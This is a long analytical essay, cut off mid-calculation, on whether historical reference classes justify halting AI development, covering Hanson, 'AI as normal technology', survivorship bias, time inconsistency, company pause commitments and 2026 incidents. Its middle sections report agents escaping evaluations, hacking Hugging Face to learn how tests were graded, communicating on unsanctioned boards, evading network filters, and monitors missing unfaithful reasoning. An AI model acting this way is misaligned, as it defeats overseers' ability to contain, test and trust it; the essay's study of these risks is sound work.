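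1. The world has gone through many large changes in the last few centuries, and most of them were unprecedented in some respect.
2. People who feared a change have often blocked it in some large region for a time, and on average those regions did badly.
3. Anyone who wants to block a new change therefore needs concrete reasons to expect it to be unusually bad compared with that record.

Hanson then considers how AI is supposed to differ from past technologies. He denies that AIs will merge into a single agent, that they amount to an alien species, or that their effects can't be forecast. He would handle job losses through insurance and use legal liability as a modest deterrent to the worse scenarios. Other differences remain, such as that AIs may be cleverer than people, may lie, or may change society faster. He doesn't think these take AI out of the class of large changes, because most earlier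 changes also broke some record.

The claim that most large changes were unprecedented is almost trivially true, because any change big enough to notice will be the first of its kind in some respect. The claim does answer people who treat novelty alone as a reason for alarm. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, feared writing would make learners forgetful, and that people later had similar fears about other tools. It adds that a run of false alarms doesn't prove the present one false, and that any claim of a break with the past has to rest on a specific difference. Hanson's list includes some differences with no obvious connection to harm, such as the absence of DNA, and others with a clear one, such as the ability to lie to testers.

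The evidence for the claim about blocked changes is thinner. Hanson gives no list of cases, and when a reader asked which changes he meant, the only example given in the discussion was nuclear energy. The reader pointed out that the United States still runs 94 reactors and China about 60, and the reply was that the potential had been vastly larger. The reactor closures in Japan and Germany support Hanson, while the delays in restricting asbestos and leaded petrol count against any general presumption in favour of going ahead. Nobody has the lists needed to calculate an average over all restrictions.

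Another reader objected that opponents who are right usually win, so the changes they stopped are missing from the historical record. As an invented example, suppose 80 of 100 proposed changes are good, and opponents block 15 of the 20 bad ones and 10 of the 80 good ones. Of the 75 that go ahead, 70 turn out well. A historian who looked only at those 75 would find that opponents had been wrong 93% of the time, although they were right in 15 of the 25 cases they won.

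The same selection affects Hanson's comparison of regions that blocked a change with regions that didn't, though he could reply that this comparison shows both outcomes. If a product proves harmful where it is on sale, other countries drop it too, and nobody then describes the country that refused it as having blocked progress. The American refusal of thalidomide stood out for little more than a year before the German company withdrew the drug. Refusals that still stand out after decades are mostly of technologies the rest of the world found worth keeping. The effect is weaker if correct opponents often lose, as the people who warned about asbestos did for most of a century.

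The record of regional bans may also be a poor guide to a worldwide halt. A country that bans a crop can limit its losses by importing the harvest and copying its neighbours later. No country could do that under a global pause, so the losses might be far larger than the regional cases suggest. A global pause might also prevent far more harm, because a regional ban gives little protection against dangers that cross borders, such as ozone depletion.

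Whether a region "did badly" also depends on whose losses count. One opponent of an AI pause argues that farming was an existential threat to hunter-gatherers and often destroyed their cultures, but that the human species went on. Blocking farming would have been right by the hunter-gatherers' own standards. Hanson similarly calls AIs our descendants and asks for the indulgence that people usually show their children. He accepts that AIs might kill their ancestors but calls this "hardly something to expect". That description would also fit an event with a 10% chance, and people buy insurance against much less likely events.

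His demand for concrete reasons is a sensible place to start. The record supplies a base rate, and evidence about the new case then raises or lowers it. Suppose 1 large change in 100 is disastrous, and that some feature is ten times as common among the disastrous changes as among the others. The chance that a change with this feature is disastrous is

(0.01 × 10) ÷ (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 9%

AI is unusually dangerous, though it will probably turn out well. Whether to restrict it depends on how bad a disaster would be, and comparing AI with the average technological change leaves that out.

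It also matters whether evidence of danger will come in time. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson expected people to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he put the chance of a sudden takeover by one AI well below 1%, because it would require an abrupt advance, in a technology that improves abilities broadly, that one project keeps secret for a long time. Each of these conditions is rare, and all three together are rarer still. But his estimate doesn't cover a slower loss of control over many systems that everybody knows about.

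### AI as normal technology

The best-developed case for treating AI like earlier technologies is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is trivial, since they compare it to electricity and the internet.

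Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from product development and adoption, and argue that adoption determines how quickly the economic effects arrive. Electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked before it saved them much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades for similar reasons. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), likewise finds that people are adopting AI in an entirely ordinary way.

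Kapoor and Narayanan's most important claim for AI restrictions is that risks, like benefits, arise mainly when people deploy AI and much less when companies develop it. If so, a halt to training targets the wrong stage. They recommend what they call resilience, which includes stronger defences against cyberattacks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they add that a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts an activity before harm appears, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The strict halting rule always restricts an activity before harm appears. Whether it burdens people who didn't cause the harm depends on the danger. If a fraudster uses a company's chatbot, the fraudster causes the harm, but if a company's own agents break into somebody's computers,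 the company causes it.

That example is real, and it poses a problem for the claim about deployment. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how the test was graded. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository. Nobody had deployed these agents to customers. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that connecting agents to a network is already a form of deployment, and that better containment would have prevented the break-in. If so, a rule about deployment would also have to cover work inside the laboratory.

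They accept that their safety argument has no statistics behind it either, writing that there is "no useful reference class" for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. This is consistent with their comparison with electricity, because the history of factories can show how fast organisations change without showing how likely a machine is to escape control. But their optimism about safety needs separate support. They find it in how organisations adopt tools, since a company gives a system important work only after the system has done well at less important work. A system that behaves well because it has recognised a test would get through that filter. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that better detection can solve.

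Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more observations resolved the question. Waiting for more evidence was safe in that case because the observations were bound to come years before any impact. Waiting is riskier with an AI system if the decisive evidence about it arrives only after somebody has built it.

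The 2025 essay also makes checkable predictions, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events such as elections. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on LessWrong, argues that this prediction is becoming outdated. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie; the gap was 20 points in spring 2025. AI systems also took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A tie with professional teams doesn't refute the prediction, but the prediction will soon fail if the trend continues.

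The "normal technology" position on self-improvement has become more conditional. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from 2025, maintains that an AI that improved its own design still couldn't overcome obstacles outside itself. In July 2026 Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, called the framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, see debates about AI's future as mostly philosophical disagreements over how to read the history of technology, but the dispute over self-improvement is now easier to settle because the two sides could agree on what to measure.

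### Three differences that might matter

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that it is hard to defend the claim that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology, since automated planning, learning from feedback and self-copying software all have long histories. People who put AI in a class of its own usually rely on three features: it can act against the people in charge of it, it can help improve itself, and it could cause harm that leaves no chance to try again.

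There is now plenty of evidence that AI systems can act against their overseers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged this reckless but found no attempt at concealment.

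Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person. The objection is fair, since the agents mostly seem to have been pursuing their assigned tasks by forbidden means. But a regulator doesn't need to settle what the agents wanted. Safety tests are less reliable for an AI agent than for a bridge because the agent may find a way around them.

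Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, cites the Morris worm of 1988 as a precedent. A graduate student released a program that copied itself between computers, and within a day it had infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet. Some institutions disconnected themselves for days. Computer scientists then set up an emergency response team, and the internet recovered. If the agent incidents belong in the same class as the worm, this precedent is fairly reassuring. However, the worm could only repeat the tricks its author had written, while agents can search for new ones and keep trying for long periods.

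The evidence on self-improvement is mixed. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) states that no earlier technology could speed up its own development autonomously. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to make Narayanan and Kapoor's list of things AI can't do irrelevant. The same group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

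Against this, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They accept that AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to verify, but doubt that this carries over to tasks where it isn't. Their test will need repeating, because results for mid-2026 agents may not hold for long. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even fully automated AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence.

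*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes two signs that AI is still on a normal path: simple scaling trends still predict performance, and chips, energy and data still limit it. Developers are still short of chips and electricity. But both signs concern the speed of progress, and agents can break out of a test environment while progress stays on trend.

No AI system has yet caused a harm that humanity could not recover from, so the claim that one might rests on forecasts and argument. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens also carry this risk to some degree. Hanson's remedy of liability would not work after such a harm, because nobody would be left to sue. It could also fall short after a much smaller catastrophe, because the damages could exceed any company's assets.

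No earlier technology has all three features. But a long enough list of features will make any technology unique, so the combination proves little unless the features make disaster more likely. They do seem to. The history of technology is reassuring because people learned from failures, as when engineers built better steam boilers after earlier ones exploded. A system that evades tests makes failures harder to spot in advance, one that improves quickly leaves less time to correct them, and an unrecoverable failure can't be corrected at all.

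### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, a LessWrong discussion, gives the example of predicting something about a friend, Josh, who is male, likes jazz, was born in Germany and has a freckle on his toe. Each description puts him in a different group with different odds, so a forecaster can almost always find a group that gives the desired answer.

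Hans Reichenbach, quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), named the reference class problem in 1949. People usually raise it against frequentism, the view that a probability is the rate at which something happens in a class of cases. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that other interpretations of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of personal belief, have their own versions of it. Someone who rejects statistics about past technologies and relies on judgment therefore still has to decide what AI resembles.

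The launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 shows how much can depend on the choice of class. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely, but the record looked worse for cold launches, and *Challenger* launched at about 31°F (−1°C). Inspectors had examined the boosters from 23 flights and found damaged rubber seals on all four launched below 66°F (19°C), compared with three of the 19 launched at or above that temperature. Engineers at the company that made the boosters, including Roger Boisjoly, advised against launching because cold might stiffen the seals, but NASA went ahead and seven people died.

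*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the *Challenger* disaster to answer the objection that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and those in charge still had to choose, since doing nothing was one of the options. The paper is right about the need to decide, but the engineers had 23 sets of seals to examine and a physical explanation for the damage, which is more than anybody has for an AI catastrophe.

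Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For *Challenger*, that class is cold launches, though there were only four. For AI, narrowing the class soon leaves too little data. "Technologies" has thousands of members, but most have little in common with a language model. "Technologies that could kill most people" has perhaps two or three, and none of them has yet done so.

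### Which rule is it?

The reference class we choose for AI affects the odds we assign to its outcomes. A similar problem arises when we judge a restriction as a general policy. Any halt can be described as an instance of many rules, each covering different cases, and the verdict can depend on which rule we evaluate.

We can extend the example of 1,000 AI systems, 900 narrow and 100 advanced, to show this. Permitting all of them leads to a loss of 9,010 units, and halting all of them leads to a loss of 990. Suppose we add 19,000 other technologies, 40 of which are harmful and cause a loss of 50 each. Permitting these technologies loses 2,000 units, and halting them loses 18,960. Suppose also that the case at hand is one medical model from a careful developer, with a 0.05% chance of causing a loss of 1,000.

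| Rule | Expected cost of halting | Expected cost of permitting | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Halt unproven technology" | 19,950 | 11,010 | Permit |
| "Halt unproven AI" | 990 | 9,010 | Halt |
| "Halt this model" | About 1 | 0.5 | Permit |

All three verdicts follow from the same facts, so advocates can get the verdict they want by choosing how broadly to describe the technology. An opponent of AI restrictions will ask what would have happened if governments had halted every unproven technology since 1800. A supporter will ask about halting unproven AI, and the medical developer will ask only about halting its own model.

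Narrowing the class to a single model doesn't solve the problem, because "halt this model" covers only one case, and judging it as a rule is the same as reasoning case by case. Adding ever finer exceptions to a broader rule has the same result, which is why critics worry that rule consequentialism collapses into case-by-case reasoning.

The broad descriptions, by contrast, fail because each verdict averages over cases that need different treatment. This is true of "unproven technology" and also of "unproven AI", since almost all the danger in the example comes from the 100 advanced models. Officials should keep dividing a class as long as the parts call for different policies, and stop when an outsider could no longer tell which part a case belongs to. In the example, they would stop at "advanced models" and "narrow systems". They could divide the advanced models further if they had a good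 test for which ones were dangerous.

The meaning of "unproven AI" can also change while the wording stays the same. Some opponents of a pause expect AI to eventually produce nearly all economic growth, so that stopping it would amount to stopping technology, much as a pause on electricity in 1880 would have done. If they are right, the growth lost by halting unproven AI will increase every year. Halting only the largest general-purpose models would sacrifice less growth, though probably not much less if those models produce it.

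### Tests for a fair class

Nobody can prove that one class is the correct one, but some choices are clearly worse than others. Three tests help to tell them apart:

- The proposer defines the class before working out what it implies, and preferably before the dispute began.
- Two outsiders with the same definition would draw up nearly the same list of members.
- The proposer chose the defining features because they bear on the question, and would keep the class if its record pointed the other way.

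| Class | Defined in advance? | Checkable? | Free of tailoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large changes of recent centuries (Hanson) | Yes; he has argued this way for years | Poorly; "large" and "blocked" are vague | Partly; successful blocks tend to drop out |
| General-purpose technologies (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Yes; economists defined it in the 1990s | Fairly well | Yes for the speed of adoption, less so for safety |
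| Computer worms (Azhar) | No; the comparison followed the incidents | Yes | Partly; no worm could have killed everyone |
| Technologies that could kill most people | Yes | Not for AI, whose membership is in dispute | Yes |
| Things with all three special features | No | Partly | No; AI is the only member |

General-purpose technologies are the best comparison for AI, but only on the question of how quickly it will spread. On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities. That reason is honest, but the exclusion removes some of the most dangerous cases from the class.

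The strict halting rule uses its own class, "things that nobody has proven safe". The definition is clear and predates any dispute about AI, but almost everything new fits it, so membership is hardly evidence of danger.

For narrow systems, a regulator can usually find a class that passes all three tests. A dosing chatbot belongs with other medical software, whose errors hospitals have recorded for decades. For the most advanced models, no class passes all three on the question of catastrophe. History therefore supports neither the presumption in favour of going ahead that Hanson wants nor a presumption that the models are dangerous. The remaining evidence is about the models themselves, such as how often agents break their restrictions, and it supports only a wide range of estimates.

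### A record that only survivors can keep

Even a class that passed every test would contain no human extinctions, however dangerous the past was. If one had happened, nobody would be here to record it.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, makes this precise with a toy model. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the chance that observers exist today if it did. Among the histories that contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in them is

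PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the share is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. Observers who estimated the catastrophe's probability from its frequency in their own past would get less than a fifth of the true value. If Q is zero, they will never find a catastrophe in their past, whatever the value of P.

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, avoids the problem for natural disasters. If cosmic events often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before anything had hit them. The Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so Tegmark and Bostrom infer that such disasters strike a planet less than once in a billion years. The limit also applies to the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions naturally. It doesn't apply to AI, which has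 no natural counterpart.

Some philosophers, including Teruji Thomas, deny that the record is misleading just because only survivors can observe it. Suppose humanity has faced 100 independent dangers. If each had a 5% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving them all was about 0.6%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it was about 90%. People who know they survived should therefore raise their odds on the lower risk by a factor of about 150, even though they could not have observed the alternative. In John Leslie's example, a prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have noticed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

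There is no settled answer on whether people may count their own existence as evidence. A related dispute is over the Doomsday Argument, that humanity will probably end sooner than expected given the number of people born so far. Radford Neal, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, objects that this conclusion depends on who is included in the reference class. Including extinct human species or the other great apes could change the probabilities by a factor of ten.

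The debate over whether survival counts as evidence matters less for AI than it might seem to. Looms, dyes and refrigerators could not have killed everyone, so their record would contain no extinctions whichever side is right. Nuclear weapons perhaps could have, and they have existed for 81 years. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, 81 years without an extinction rule out only an annual risk above roughly 3.7%, by the 3/p formula. For AI systems that could do as much damage, the count of years starts only when somebody builds one.

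## Would governments and companies keep to a halting rule?

Most of the calculations so far assume that a rule stays in force once adopted. But people may drop a halting rule the first time it stops something they want, and developers who expect this have little reason to prepare for a halt. In 2026, two leading AI companies and the US government each had to decide whether to keep to such a rule.

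### Why a good rule gets dropped

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem, which economists call time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best in advance but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. One of their examples is patents. The promise of a patent leads people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anybody could copy it. A government that looked only at that invention would therefore cancel the patent. If governments did this regularly, people would invent less.

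A threat to halt AI models can fail in the same way. Suppose a government says it will halt any large model whose developer has no safety case. With invented numbers, each model brings 100 units of benefit, and a safety case costs 10 and lowers the expected harm from 60 to 20:

With a safety case: 100 − 10 − 20 = 70

Without one: 100 − 60 = 40

If developers believe the government will halt any model without a safety case, they all prepare safety cases, no model is halted, and each is worth 70. If one developer then submits a model without a safety case, halting it is worth 0 and allowing it is worth 40, so a government that judges this case alone allows it. Other developers notice and stop preparing safety cases, and each later model is worth 40 instead of 70. By halting the model, the government would lose 40 once. If that convinced the other developers to keep preparing safety cases, the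 government would gain 30 on each later model and be ahead after two of them.

The gain depends on developers being able to satisfy the rule. They can't satisfy the strict halting rule, so a government that enforced it would get 0 from every model.

Kydland and Prescott wanted institutions that make rules slow to change. They suggested, for example, that new rules on taxes, spending and money should take effect only after a two-year delay, so that politicians could not use them to solve immediate problems.

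### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that its safety levels implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. This was milder than the strict halting rule because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had to pause only if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

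Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason. If one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. The US government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for the higher levels.

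People also change rules because they have learned something, which is not time inconsistency. A rough test is whether the reason for the change already existed when they wrote the rule. The ambiguity of the tests seems to be something learned since, but it was foreseeable in 2023 that rivals might carry on. Anthropic says it expected from the start that one company could not manage some later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then.

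The timing fits Kydland and Prescott's account. Anthropic kept its rule while compliance was manageable. In May 2025 it switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. It then rewrote the rule before the more demanding levels applied.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. But Anthropic's board could always change the policy. The company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, and by 26 May it had issued three more versions. With a two-year delay like the one Kydland and Prescott suggested, the February change would take effect in 2028.

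Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. The first is if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, and that delay would last until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk or until it loses its lead. The second is if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have good protections and its own are worse. Neither case applies in a close race with one careless rival. The burden of proof has also shifted, because Anthropic now needs strong evidence about its competitors before it has to stop.

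The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. This is the loss of credibility described in the worked example. If the criticism is right, the policy change has also left other companies with less to gain from making promises.

### Twelve companies' promises

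*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%. One criterion was a clear policy of stopping development when safeguards fall short. Four companies scored 50% on it and the other eight scored 25% or less.

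Even the best four companies made promises with exceptions or weak wording. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its highest danger level but didn't cover models already in use. Meta's promise applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a disaster, so a rival's equally dangerous model could release Meta from it. Elon Musk's company xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down. Anthropic scored 50% for the commitment it later dropped, under which it might lower its safeguards if a competitor built dangerous models without equivalent ones.

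The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company with a vague policy might still stop when it should. But a vague policy can't provide the benefits of predictability, because nobody outside the company knows what would make it stop. Stelling and colleagues also found that policies were becoming vaguer. For example, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places between February and August 2025.

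### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed the company's first pause, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. The pause had two causes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and on 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*.

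OpenAI paused partly because of a stated rule, having promised to halt at the Critical level. It acted because it could not rule out the danger, which put the burden of proof on the side that wanted to continue. But it chose the scope and length of the pause itself. Some Astra training went on under tighter security, while the largest planned run was still on hold when the company made its announcement. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release. The company had launched Astra by 11 September. It also said it would revise the framework that contained the promise.

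The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run for good. Its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, so it also paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the condition for lifting the pause, which was to confirm that the gap was closed and then test the system further with simulated attacks.

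The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. No published rule required a pause across the company after an escape, but the pause OpenAI chose had an end condition that engineers could meet in days. The short moratoria of the past similarly ended when somebody completed a definite task. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the condition.

OpenAI has since begun to turn these decisions into rules. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring structured safety documents before any of OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs could continue, but called full safety cases an aspiration. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and again before release.

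One of the August changes is a small-scale halting rule. When the monitoring system flags suspicious activity, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the run. As in the strict halting rule, the burden of proof is on those who want to continue, but a false alarm wastes a few hours of computing rather than blocking a technology. People can also meet the condition for resuming by reading logs. The monitoring can still miss things, because a model's written reasoning, which the monitors examine, doesn't always reflect what it is doing (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

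### The two withdrawn models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order issued the same month called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an analysis that calls the result a licensing system in practice.

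This was the closest any government has come to halting a leading model, and it seems to have been a case-by-case decision. Officials briefed some companies on the framework in August, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework did not define what counted as a sufficient national risk. Companies also didn't know how long a review would take. The withdrawal may have been justified, but a developer that doesn't know what leads to a withdrawal can't prepare the right evidence, and may conclude that good relations with officials matter more.

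| Decision | Rule stated beforehand | How it was applied |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Company changed the rule before it required a pause |
| Two Anthropic models withdrawn, June | No public definition of a dangerous model | Case by case; restored after 19 days |
| OpenAI's first pause, disclosed in August | Halt at the Critical level | Rule supplied part of the trigger; company chose the rest |
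| OpenAI's second pause, September | None for an escape | Case by case, with a stated release condition |

The US government would probably not keep to a long halt at present. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that in September President Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

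### When half the developers halt

Anthropic's argument that a lone pause can make things worse is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose ten developers each carry an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If five of them halt and the others carry on as before, it falls to

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

But customers, engineers and computers may move to the five companies that remain. If each of those companies doubles its work and so runs its risk twice, the total risk is 18% again, and the halt has ended five companies' business without reducing the risk. If all ten models share one fatal flaw, the halt achieves nothing even without such a move.

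A halting rule can be worse than no rule if only the careful developers halt. Suppose five careful developers each carry a 1% risk and five careless ones each carry 3%. The combined risk from all ten is 18% if the risks are independent.

| Who halts | Others do no extra work | Others take over all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18% | 18% |
| The five careful developers | 14% | 26% |
| The five careless developers | 5% | 10% |

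A voluntary halt by careful developers reduces the risk if careless developers take over less than about a third of the work the careful ones give up. Above that share, it increases the risk. A legal halt that also reaches the careless developers reduces the risk in either case, which is a strong reason to prefer laws to voluntary pledges.

Nobody has measured what share of halted AI work would move to rivals, but climate economists have estimated something similar for countries that cut emissions while others do not. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compares a dozen models and reports that between 5% and 19% of the reduction reappears elsewhere. AI work could move faster than steelworks, because a customer can switch to another chatbot in an afternoon. But chips are scarce, so rivals can't absorb much work unless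 they also get the computers that the halted companies were using. A short training halt also gives customers no immediate reason to leave, because existing products can keep running, as ChatGPT did throughout OpenAI's September pause.

### What developers do when they expect a halt

A halting rule can make developers invest in evidence of safety, but only if they expect officials to enforce it and believe that evidence would satisfy them. Suppose a model is worth 100 to its developer, and research that costs 30 has an even chance of producing the evidence the rule requires. If the developer is certain that the rule will hold, the research has an expected value of 50 − 30 = 20. If it thinks there is an even chance that officials will give way, it expects 50 without the research and 45 with it, so it waits. The research pays only if enforcement is more than 60% likely. Under the strict halting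 rule the research never pays, because no evidence would satisfy the rule, and the developer does better to spend its money on lobbying or moving abroad.

Some evidence suggests that halting rules lead to investment in safety. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as what it monitors, and the company moved safety research into its secured systems first. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither company was responding to an outside regulator.

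Restricted activities are easiest to relocate when they are services. Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there in March 2023, and the service returned four weeks later with better privacy notices and age checks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to get around the block rose. A large training run is much harder to move than a chat session, though a company can choose the country of its next data centre years ahead.

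A rule that halts work after reported accidents also gives people a reason not to report them. American aviation regulators reduced this problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system that NASA has run since 1976. An AI regulator could similarly be more lenient about an escape that a developer reports within a day than about one the regulator finds later, but it would still need to pause the affected run.

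Governments have kept to a long halt before, but they also found ways around it. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and in 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan extended the halt to 1936. Navies competed in cruisers instead, many of them just under the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers were well over the limit, although their governments declared otherwise. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. In 1937, after the limits had lapsed, it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum size, and Britain and the United States also started new battleships.

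Activity can also speed up before a halt begins. The United States carried out 37 nuclear tests in the seven weeks before the 1958 moratorium.

For AI, the rush at the end of a halt may be the more dangerous one. Suppose a halt lasts six years and the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two years. When the halt ends, a developer could immediately train a model with eight times as much computing power as before for the same money. Without the halt, it could have tested a model after each of the three doublings. Ending the halt in stages, with a limit that rises by one doubling at a time, would restore those tests, but companies would press officials to skip some stages.

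### Verification and treaties

Supporters of a pause have answers to much of this. Many of them never proposed that only some developers stop, so a calculation in which five of ten carry on supports a treaty. The company leaders seem to agree. Condon reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, and Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks for government help with monitoring and coordination. Companies that promise to stop only if others do may all carry on, like the factories on Smith's river, so somebody has to organise the first step. American competition law may also discourage rivals from organising it themselves.

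Advocates also argue that large training runs are hard to hide, because they need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored buildings illustrates this. Each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, so 16 of them running for a whole year would manage

16 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations

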